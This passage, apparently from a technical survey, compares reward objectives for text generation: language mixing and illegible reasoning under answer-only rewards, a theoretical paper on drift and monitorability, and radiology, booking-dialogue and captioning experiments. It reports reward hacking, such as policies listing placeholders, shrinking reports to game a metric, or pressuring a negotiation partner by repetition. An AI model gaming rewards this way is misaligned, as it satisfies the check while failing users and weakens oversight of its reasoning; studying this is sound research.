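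This shows up as a drop in success when people replace the trained listener. Neither a language-model term nor an image term would detect it, since every caption was good English and described the target correctly.

### Reasoning in mixed languages

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a checker compares only the final answer with the correct one. The policy itself is then the main reader of the reasoning, which it uses to produce the answer. Since the policy changes with every update, it resembles a listener trained jointly with the speaker.

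*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained in this way without any supervised examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

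Training included a KL penalty at the usual weight of 0.001, but every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy. The penalty could slow change between replacements, but the policy could still keep moving further from the original model.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first gave supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language:

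$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A trial on a model with 7 billion parameters compared training with and without this reward. Consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually worsened without it. Performance in mathematics was about the same, and coding became slightly worse. However, the formula only counts which language each word belongs to, so the translation policy's "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" would get full marks.

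Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing to training that rewards correct answers. They gave several models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained with such a reward, switched languages on 8.8% of the problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, which was, switched on 77.4%. On English versions of the problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6%.

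The results for DeepSeek's models did not fit DeepSeek's own account. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although R1 was trained with the consistency reward. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may have arisen because they always took the most probable next token. R1-Zero did write a larger share of its tokens in the other language, so which model mixes languages more depends on whether one counts problems or tokens.

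Across saved versions of a smaller model, language mixing increased with the number of training steps. Within a GRPO group, answers that mixed languages were more often correct, so training reinforced them, along with the switches they contained. Some switches seem useful. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token and has one mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

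To test whether mixing languages helped, Li, Xin and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English when it answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model had therefore been switching languages both where it helped and where it hurt.

Rewarding correct answers can also lead a model to stop using the user's language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes GRPO training on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, in which the model's reasoning reverted to the dominant language of its original training. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a language-consistency reward improved accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Some users can read reasoning in English, but it is useless to someone who reads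 only Korean.

### Illegible reasoning and a faulty host

A bilingual reader can usually follow text that mixes languages. Jose (2025) reported a more serious problem in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, where models wrote apparently meaningless passages and then gave sensible answers. Removing those passages made the models less accurate, which suggested that the text was useful even though people couldn't understand it.

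Part of that evidence has not held up. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, using the same code but a different company to run the model. The model attempted each of 100 difficult science questions three times, and another language model graded how illegible its reasoning was.

| Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
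| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The original host had apparently set up the model badly. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, 78% of the answers from the original host were wrong, compared with 48% from the new one. If the strange text had been an efficient private language, we would expect the version that wrote it to do better.

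Jose accepted the criticism in a reply and said that the paper did not support some of its claims. He still found it interesting that models seemed to get some use from the illegible text. He also pointed out that such text could help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it most. The rerun did not test this.

Another example of illegible reasoning is an excerpt from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." between ordinary remarks about finishing some code. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulty in reproducing this behaviour in open models and problems with using language models to detect it. Published excerpts show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, or how much of it is due to the reward rather than other parts of a company's training.

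### Can drift grow without limit?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to settle by proof what such examples can't. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here means a pass/fail reward for the final answer. They define language drift as a KL divergence between human writing and the policy:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

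Here $x$ is a question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, and $P$ gives the probability that people would write that reasoning and answer. Unlike the KL penalty, which averages over what the policy writes, drift averages over what people write, so it is large when the policy rarely produces things that people often produce. It covers both the reasoning and the answer.

Their first theorem is that reward training sets no upper limit on drift. A policy could answer every question correctly, but only after writing the reasoning people would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting one never lowers the reward below its starting level, while drift increases without bound.

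By contrast, the second theorem shows that supervised training can move the policy only a finite distance from human writing. The training has to keep the policy at least as close to the training texts as it was at the start, and those texts are a fixed distance from human writing.

According to the third theorem, whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser one allows a policy with a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the most likely correct answer, so it assigns zero probability to every other answer. Because people sometimes give those other answers, this policy's drift is infinite. Any policy with finite drift must therefore have a lower expected reward.

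Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept increasing drift as they train models on harder problems, and that the models' reasoning will become harder to monitor. This conclusion is much stronger than the theorems support.

### What the theorems leave open

Sullivan and Koller's upper limit describes possible training runs and doesn't predict what actual runs will do. They model reward training as any sequence of policies whose average reward never falls, with no sampling, gradient or KL penalty. In practice, a model trained on human text will almost never sample the reasoning that people are least likely to write, so a policy gradient would rarely reinforce it. They acknowledge that a supervised run could drift further than a reward-trained one on the same task, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

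The limit on supervised training may offer little practical protection either. It grows with the largest ratio, over all possible outputs, of the probability that people would write an output to its probability in the training data. If each token of some 256-token output were twice as likely in people's writing as in the training data, the ratio for that output would be $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Supervised training will also teach the policy to write unreadable text if the training texts are unreadable.

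The third theorem has a deeper problem, because drift can become infinite without a single unreadable sentence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 70% of people give the right one. A policy gives the wrong answer with probability $\delta$, and before either answer it writes exactly the kind of reasoning that people write when they reach it. Its drift is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{1-\delta} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{\delta}$$

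| Chance of a wrong answer | Expected reward | Language drift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 2.15 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 3.53 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

A person might have written any of the outputs in this example. The drift comes entirely from the policy no longer making people's mistakes. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9999% more than quadruples the drift but increases the reward by less than 0.01. The same calculation would apply to a supervised policy with the same accuracy, because the theorem doesn't depend on how a policy was trained.

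Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a policy keeps the usual human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, and still gives the right answer, it must have changed what that reasoning means. That would be a form of drift, similar to "Mike has a hat". But the policy could instead write the correct reasoning that a few people would write, much more often than people do. The definition counts this as drift too, although it is an improvement for anyone trying to check the reasoning.

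The theorem shows that a strict limit on this divergence lowers the highest reward a policy can reach. It doesn't show by how much, or whether a limit on unreadable text would lower it at all. Sullivan and Koller say the size of the trade-off probably depends on the task, but they report no experiment on it. They suggest that the theorem may explain why DeepSeek's language-consistency reward reduced performance, but that reward measured the choice of language, not the divergence in the theorem. The loss was also slight and did not appear in mathematics.

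### Three small models learning arithmetic

The paper's experiment tests only whether reward training makes reasoning less readable than supervised training does. Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with each method, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

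Human writing as a whole is impossible to measure, so the experiment tested readability instead. Three other small language models received the first 0% to 90% of a policy's reasoning, in steps of 10%, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the policy's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The design draws on earlier work, including *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

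The last column of the table summarises the difference across all the cut-off points. A negative number means the readers did worse with reward-trained reasoning than with supervised reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after supervised training | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
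| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Training on the reward made Llama's and Gemma's text less readable, but not Qwen's. The pattern remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't explain it. In separate tests, the policies' answers depended on their reasoning.

They attribute drift to a model having to learn something new. Before training, Qwen often solved a problem, then invented more problems and answered those too. The checker graded only the last answer, so it marked these responses wrong. If first answers had also counted, Qwen's starting accuracy would have been about 61%, so roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure and had to learn most of the arithmetic.

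Three models are too few to establish this. Qwen also differs from the others in size, original training and final accuracy, any of which might explain the result. A stronger test would train the same model on one task it can nearly do already and another it can't.

The policies also differ in style. Supervised training taught them to copy compact human solutions that lead directly to an answer. The reward-trained policies tended to restate each quantity at length, which may have made their text harder for reader models with a billion parameters or fewer to process than it would be for a person. Their reasoning is still ordinary English, but it contains odd mistakes. One Llama run wrote that the cost of a dog was $100, when $100 was the price of grooming it. In a problem where Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron's 25, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Both final answers were correct, so the reward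 did not discourage either error.

Sullivan and Koller also replaced the outside readers with policies from the other four runs of the same model and method. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma policies understood one another less well than supervised ones did, which the researchers interpret as each run drifting in its own direction. However, the supervised runs had all imitated the same worked solutions, so one would expect them to understand one another better even if the reward-trained runs had not drifted apart.

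### When readable reasoning costs nothing

Larger tests have had mixed results. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied how faithfully and informatively models' reasoning reflects what they compute, across several model families. Training on correct answers sometimes improved this early on, but the gains depended strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Models that got better at solving problems did not necessarily reason more transparently.

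Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, then asked a second model to infer the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two results agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. After training, sufficiency had fallen on 17 of the 40 tasks, and on 19 the policy's answer depended less on its own reasoning.

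The reasoning in these cases became less useful but did not turn into gibberish. On a task about rearranging matrices, for example, it shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. This probably happened because the model could solve many of the puzzles without writing anything out, so its reward did not depend on the reasoning. On the tasks with the least useful reasoning, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy.

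Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. This is some evidence against the idea that learning something new causes drift, although a large gain can also come from a simple change such as learning when to stop. The two experiments also tested readability differently, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before the reward training raised both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and accuracy then matched that of training on correct answers alone. These results are consistent with the third theorem, which applies to the highest reward that any policy could reach. A policy still below that level may have room to become both more accurate and easier to read.

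## Both kinds of objective tested on radiology reports and booking dialogues

Few of the experiments described so far trained the same system on each kind of reward. Researchers have come close with chest X-ray reports, comparing rewards for wording with rewards for correct diagnoses. Booking dialogues allow a looser comparison, between policies that imitate human replies and policies rewarded for giving customers what they asked for.

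### A false diagnosis in familiar words

After examining a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a findings section listing what is present and absent. Much of it is stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax or pleural effusion", meaning no collapsed lung and no fluid around the lungs. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to write this section from the image and pointed out that n-gram overlap handles negation badly.

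Suppose that the reference reads "no pleural effusion". The output "mild pleural effusion" shares two of its three words and one of its two word pairs with the reference. An empty output and an unrelated true sentence such as "the heart is normal" share none. Of the three, the output that wrongly reports an effusion gets the highest overlap score. CIDEr's rarity weights don't help much, because "no" occurs in almost every report and so gets little weight.

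Liu and colleagues built a second reward from CheXpert, a rule-based program that reads a report and marks each of 12 diagnoses as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The program labels both the generated report and the reference. For diagnosis $t$, let $p_t$ be 1 if the generated report is positive, 0.5 if it is uncertain, and 0 if it is negative or doesn't mention the diagnosis. Let $p^*_t$ be the same number for the reference. The reward is

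$$r = \sum_t \big[\,p_t\,p^*_t + (1-p_t)(1-p^*_t)\,\big]$$

Each diagnosis adds 1 to the score when the two reports agree, 0 when they contradict each other, and 0.5 when either is uncertain. The score compares the reports' content and doesn't measure patient outcomes. It can't detect the radiologist's mistakes in the reference report, and it doesn't test whether another doctor could act on the generated report.

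### What the label reward gained and lost

After supervised training, Liu and colleagues trained the network on CIDEr alone, on label agreement alone, or on both, with label agreement weighted by 10. The results below are for MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 200,000 reports. Precision is the share of positive labels in the generated reports that also appear in the references. Recall is the share of the references' positive labels that the generated reports include.

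| System | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | Label accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward | 1.153 | 0.307 | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 |
| Label reward | 0.956 | 0.284 | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 |
| Both rewards | 1.046 | 0.306 | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 |
| Text generator that receives no image | 0.716 | 0.272 | 0.803 | not given | not given |
| Always "no disease" | none | none | 0.828 | none | none |

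Training on CIDEr produced the closest match to the radiologists' wording, but its label accuracy was barely higher than that of a rule that labels every patient healthy. The network never correctly reported an enlarged heart, one of the most common labels in the data. Wording scores are also weak evidence that a system uses the image. A generator that received no image still got a ROUGE-L of 0.272, compared with 0.307 for the best system, because many sentences recur across reports.

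The network trained on both rewards had almost the same label accuracy as the one trained on labels alone, and almost the same ROUGE-L as the one trained on CIDEr.

However, the label reward made the network miss more disease. For every 1,000 positive labels in the references, the CIDEr-trained network got 360 right and added about 500 false ones, while the network trained with the label reward alone got 227 right and added about 130 false ones. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.39 for the CIDEr reward, 0.33 for the label reward and 0.34 for the two rewards together. Copying the report of the most similar training image also gives 0.39.

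The formula explains the lost recall. If a disease has a probability $q$ of appearing in the reference, reporting it earns $q$ on average, while denying it or leaving it out earns $1-q$. To maximize reward, the policy should therefore report a disease only when $q$ is above 0.5. With a 30% chance of pneumonia, leaving it out earns 0.7 and reporting it earns 0.3, although a doctor would want it reported. Calling the disease uncertain always earns 0.5, which never beats the better of the other two choices. Liu and colleagues also attribute the poor recall to the reward, and they note that missed disease matters most in screening.

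On a smaller collection called Open-I, the label reward made little difference to accuracy. Only 5.4% of Open-I's labels are positive, compared with 16.7% in MIMIC-CXR, so a report that describes no disease already gets nearly the full reward. Accuracy was 0.916 with the CIDEr reward, 0.917 with the label reward and 0.918 with both. Always answering "no disease" scored 0.911, and the generator without an image scored 0.914. Training on labels alone cut CIDEr from 1.490 to 0.707, below the 0.747 of the generator without an image.

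A co-author who had practised medicine read a sample of the MIMIC-CXR reports. The network trained on both rewards usually described fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts correctly, but it made serious errors about tubes and lung lesions. Neither this network nor an earlier system described most of the findings well, especially when the patient had a disease. Liu and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether their system was better, despite its scores. They also found that deleting repeated sentences made the reports more readable but lowered their CIDEr score.

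### When the n-gram reward did better

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) later checked content in more detail in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*. They used RadGraph, a model trained on radiologists' annotations, to extract body parts and observations, mark each observation as present, uncertain or absent, and record relations such as which body part an observation concerns. Their reward is an F1 score for the overlap between the facts in the generated report and those in the reference. "No pleural effusion" and "mild pleural effusion" still share a body part, but the effusion is marked absent in one and present in the other.

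On MIMIC-CXR, the RadGraph reward improved both content and wording. Supervised training gave a BLEU of 10.5 and an F1 of 44.8 for five common diagnoses. The best version of the reward raised these to 11.4 and 62.2. A stricter version, which gave credit for an observation only if its relations also matched, reached 11.6 and 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect it was too restrictive.

A similar reward failed in a newer system. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, started from RadVLM, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already had supervised training on over a million image and text pairs. They ran GRPO with eight reports per image and four different rewards:

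- GLEU, the n-gram score that Google had used for translation
- BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations
- RadGraph F1
- RadCliQ, a mixture of wording and content scores designed to agree with radiologists

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Diagnosis F1 | RadGraph F1 | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 26.0 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 207 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 209 |
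| BERTScore | 29.0 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 171 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 93 |

The GLEU reward improved every measure in the study and came within a point of RadCliQ on diagnoses. The RadGraph reward cut reports to less than half their length and made every measure worse except RadGraph F1. Even on that measure, the policy trained on RadGraph scored 20.1, compared with 25.3 for the one trained on GLEU. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking. The RadGraph policy's score may be low because they trained it on a "complete" version of RadGraph F1 and evaluated it with a "partial" one. If the complete version gives credit only when all the details match, a few safe statements may score higher than a full report.

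An n-gram reward probably works better here than in the train example because radiologists use such standard phrasing that a correct report rarely loses points for an unusual paraphrase. When eight sampled reports share most of their sentences, the words that differ may well be the ones that state the diagnosis. RadVLM also started out much more capable than the 2019 network. These measures are automatic, though, so they don't show whether a radiologist would prefer the GLEU-trained policy's reports.

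### Unordered findings and adjustable recall

Two papers from 2026 address particular faults in the earlier rewards. Findings can appear in any order, but a score such as ROUGE-L depends on their order. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, treat a report as an unordered set of sentences. A fixed network turns each sentence into a vector, and the distance $d$ between two vectors is small when the sentences have similar meanings. If $A$ holds the vectors of the generated sentences and $B$ those of the reference, one version of the distance between reports is

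$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B} d(a,b) + \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A} d(a,b)\right)$$

The first sum penalizes generated sentences that have no counterpart in the reference, and the second penalizes omissions. The reward is $1-D$. Another version uses only the worst-matched sentence in either report, so one invented or missing finding can determine the whole score.

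Gulluk and colleagues trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On MIMIC-CXR, the average diagnosis F1 was 0.495 with supervised training, 0.515 with the worst-sentence reward, and 0.473 with a reward for exact matches. On a second dataset, the averaged distance did best overall, but it lowered the smallest model's RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224. A reward based on this distance is still a similarity reward, and it depends on the sentence vectors to separate "no pleural effusion" from "mild pleural effusion", which contain nearly the same words.

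Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, deal with the missed diagnoses. Their reward is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{n-gram}} + 0.9\,\big[\lambda\,\text{precision} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{recall}\big]$$

where $R_{\text{n-gram}}$ is a mixture of BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and the other terms compare 14 labels with the reference. During training, each example gets a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the network receives that value as an input. A hospital could then choose a low $\lambda$ for screening, where a missed disease is the greater danger, and a high one for confirming a suspected diagnosis, without retraining the network.

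As intended, precision rose and recall fell as $\lambda$ increased. F1 was highest at $\lambda = 0.3$. Compared with a policy trained without the label reward, that setting raised recall from 0.396 to 0.656, F1 from 0.459 to 0.571 and BLEU from 0.153 to 0.159, while precision fell from 0.546 to 0.505. Rewarding correct labels therefore doesn't have to make a policy miss more disease. The loss in the 2019 experiment came from a reward that treated a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

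### How MultiWOZ scores a conversation

MultiWOZ is a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a customer and another plays a clerk who can look up hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. A policy trained on it receives the conversation so far and writes the clerk's next reply. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) describes the three standard scores. BLEU compares each reply with the human clerk's and is used to measure fluency. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offers something that meets the customer's requirements. The success rate is the share in which it also provides every detail the customer asked for, such as a phone number.

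Researchers often add these into one number, which *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) gives as

$$\text{Combined} = \text{BLEU} + 0.5\,(\text{Inform} + \text{Success})$$

All three scores are computed on text in which placeholders replace specific details. For example, a reply says that TRAIN leaves at TIME, whatever the actual train and time. This means the policy doesn't have to copy names and numbers, but it also hides mistakes in them. The replies with 9:45 and 9:15 in the train example would be identical. *Simulated Chats* adds that research groups insert placeholders in slightly different ways, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

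"Success" also means less here than it would in a real booking service. The customer's lines come from the recorded conversation and don't change in response to the policy's replies. Nobody books anything, and the program only checks that the right kinds of placeholder appear.

### Task reward on words and on latent actions

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, used this success rate as a reward. In their first method, every word was an action, so the reward could change any part of the policy's language. In the second, a network first chose a latent action, a code that summarises what the reply should do, and a decoder turned the code into words:

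$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation}) = p(\text{reply} \mid z)\; p(z \mid \text{conversation})$$

The code $z$ consisted of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, giving about $10^{13}$ combinations. The network first learned what the codes meant through supervised training to reproduce human replies. The reward then changed only the choice of code, with the decoder fixed. *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (Wen, Miao and colleagues, 2017) had used the same idea with at most 100 codes. This approach resembles the image game in which the reward trained only the choice among captions from a fixed captioner.

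The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a policy predicts the human clerks' replies. A perplexity of 4 is roughly equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. The combined scores can be calculated from the other columns.

| Policy | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.3% | 61.0% | 85.0 |
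| Baseline with task reward on words | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.1% | 81.2 |
| Latent actions, supervised only | 4.05 | 19.1 | 68.0% | 57.4% | 81.8 |
| Latent actions with task reward | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 93.8 |

The baseline learned by imitating the human replies and never received BLEU as a reward. The experiment therefore compares imitation with a task reward and doesn't show how a policy trained on BLEU would have performed.

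Rewarding individual words raised the success rate by 18 percentage points but made the replies incoherent. When a customer asked to leave on a certain day and arrive by a certain time, the policy generated "TRAIN is leaving PLACE on DAY on DAY on TRAIN TRAIN COUNT TRAIN leaving", where the capitalized words are placeholders. The scoring program checks for placeholders and doesn't penalize repetition or bad grammar, so each extra placeholder is another chance to include one the customer asked for. The latent-action policy's reply gave the train's departure and arrival times, followed by "Would you like me to book that for you?"

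The combined score barely reflects the difference in readability. The policy that lists placeholders scores 81.2, while the latent-action policy scored 81.8 before reward training, when it wrote ordinary replies. BLEU can't fall below zero, so a policy that starts with a BLEU of 18.9 loses at most 18.9 points if it stops writing readable English. It can make up for that loss by raising the inform and success rates by 18.9 percentage points each.

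Zhao and colleagues also tried alternating the word-level reward with supervised training, with one supervised update for every 100 reward updates. This produced readable replies but limited how far success could rise.

To compare methods, they plotted reward against perplexity. If version $i$ of a policy, saved during training, has perplexity $p_i$ and average reward $R_i$, the curve shows the best reward available under each perplexity limit $x$:

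$$f(x) = \max\{R_i : p_i < x\}$$

With a limit of 6, for example, a developer could use the latent-action policy, which has a success rate of 79%. The word-level policy in the table reaches the same rate only if the limit is above 17. The curve is more informative than a single combined score because it doesn't fix how much weight to give language and success. However, perplexity measures how well a policy predicts what people wrote, not how its own replies read, and Zhao and colleagues did not ask people to judge the replies.

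### A negotiator with five sentences

Deal or No Deal is a game in which two players talk to agree on how to divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the objects. If they reach a deal, each earns the value of what they receive. Zhao and colleagues trained policies against a fixed simulated partner trained on human games.

| Policy | Perplexity | Average reward | Deals reached | Distinct replies |
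|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Baseline with task reward on words | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, supervised only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions with task reward | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level policy scored highest but used only five different sentences in 200 test games. In one game, the players had to divide four books, a hat and a ball. The policy generated "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner first answered that it had to have the hat, worth 6 points to it, but then agreed to take the books, worth 4, and the policy scored 10 points.

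These sentences are grammatical, partly because training included one supervised update for every four reward updates. The problem is the strategy, which exploits a partner that gives in to repetition. A person might refuse or walk away. The latent-action policy earned slightly less, but it asked about the partner's preferences and proposed different splits, in one game offering "the rest" in exchange for the hat and balls. That variety suggests it relied less on one weakness of the simulator, though only games against people could confirm this.

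### Keeping the language while raising success

Leaving the decoder unchanged doesn't guarantee readable replies, because the reward can favour codes that were rare in supervised training. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas, 2022) replaced the symbols with continuous numbers and could reach record success rates on MultiWOZ with a BLEU of practically zero. In one example, a customer books a hotel and asks for the reference number, and the policy answers with a long string of hotel names, reference numbers and phone numbers, most of them repeated many times.

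They slowed the damage with a KL penalty, which discouraged codes far from those typical of supervised training, and by reusing earlier successful replies in training. Reuse helped more, especially with BLEU, but too much of it kept the policy from exploring. The table compares the result, TCUP, with other systems listed in the paper. The combined scores again follow from the other columns.

| System | Training | BLEU | Inform | Success | Combined |
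|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDSA | Supervised | 20.7 | 87.9% | 79.4% | 104.4 |
| MarCo | Supervised | 17.3 | 94.5% | 87.2% | 108.2 |
| LAVA | Task reward on latent symbols | 10.8 | 95.9% | 93.5% | 105.5 |
| TCUP | Task reward on continuous codes | 10.3 | 96.3% | 95.9% | 106.4 |
| TCUP with symbols | Task reward on latent symbols | 14.3 | 96.1% | 92.1% | 108.4 |

The task reward produced the highest success rates, but better supervised models also made large gains. MarCo had a higher success rate than the 2019 latent-action policy and a BLEU score 4.5 points higher. Better imitation could therefore achieve much of the improvement that seemed to need a task reward in 2019.

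The highest success rates also cast doubt on the check. One policy reached 95.9%, but Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of only 82.3% for the human clerks' replies. Differences in scoring may account for some of the gap, but the policy is unlikely to serve customers that much better than people do. More likely, long replies full of details pass the check more often.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Language Modeling for End-to-End Task Oriented Dialog*, raised success without lowering BLEU by rewarding one token at a time. The policy sees the human reply up to some point and samples the next token. It earns a reward if the token matches the human's and a penalty if it gets a key placeholder, such as an address, wrong. Key placeholders count five times as much as other tokens, so two of them in a ten-token reply make up 56% of the weight instead of 20%. Training alternates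 between this reward and ordinary imitation.

This raised the success rate of a model that had finished supervised training from 76.7% to 80.1%, its inform rate from 87.2% to 89.0% and its BLEU from 18.6 to 19.0. The policy also had to infer the customer's requirements itself, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table above. The reward compares tokens with a reference and never checks whether the conversation succeeds, so it is a similarity reward with better weights. It weights tokens by their importance to the customer, while CIDEr weights them by rarity. The gain is modest, but the reward doesn't encourage the policy to list placeholders, because an extra one doesn't match the next token in the human reply.

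These dialogue policies are small by current standards, and they fill in templates for a customer who can't respond. A current language-model agent can call a booking system, so a developer can check its bookings instead of looking for placeholders. The agent then gets no reward for listing hotel names, but it may still get a simulated customer to give in by repeating itself, as happened with the negotiation partner.

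## Both kinds of objective tested on captions, route directions and code

The booking scores are based on counting placeholders in text that no customer acts on. Captions and route directions can be tested more directly, because researchers can give them to people and count how many pick the right image or reach the right place. Programs are even easier to test, since a computer can run them. In the caption and code experiments below, researchers also trained the same policy on different rewards.

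### A reward for telling images apart

Training on CIDEr can leave captions unfinished, and even complete captions tend to be vague. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows two photographs, one of a jet taking off from a runway and one of a jet above the clouds. A captioner trained on CIDEr wrote "a large airplane is flying in the sky" for both.

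To discourage this, they used a listener, a network that gives a score $s(I,c)$ for how well caption $c$ matches image $I$. The listener had learned from human captions and stayed frozen while the captioner trained. Its loss for a caption is

$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[0.2 + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[0.2 + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. $I'$ stands for any other image in a batch of 128, and $c'$ for any caption written for one of those images. The loss is zero if the caption matches its own image better than any other image by at least 0.2, and the image matches its own caption better than any other caption by the same margin. Only the closest competitor counts, so a caption that rules out 126 of the other images but fits the last one equally well still incurs a loss.

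This loss doesn't penalize bad grammar, so Luo and colleagues combined it with CIDEr:

$$R = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda\,L(c,I)$$

They also tried combining the listener's loss with the supervised objective, but the combination was harder to train. A small weight on the listener's loss had little effect, and a larger one made the captions abruptly less fluent.

For the main test, the researchers paired 1,000 images with similar ones and showed five people each pair, along with the caption for one of the images. The table gives the share of captions for which at least four of the five chose the right image. Random guessing would give 19%.

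| Captions | People's success | Listener's success | CIDEr | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82.4% | 74.3% | none | none |
| Supervised training | 59.1% | 68.6% | 1.220 | 0.391 |
| CIDEr reward | 56.0% | 68.2% | 1.260 | 0.387 |
| CIDEr and listener, λ = 1 | 61.7% | 72.6% | 1.277 | 0.397 |
| CIDEr and listener, λ = 10 | 64.6% | 79.8% | 1.143 | 0.354 |

Training on CIDEr alone raised CIDEr scores, but people did slightly worse with the resulting captions than with captions from supervised training. Although the drop is small enough to be chance and didn't appear with a simpler captioner, the higher scores didn't help people.

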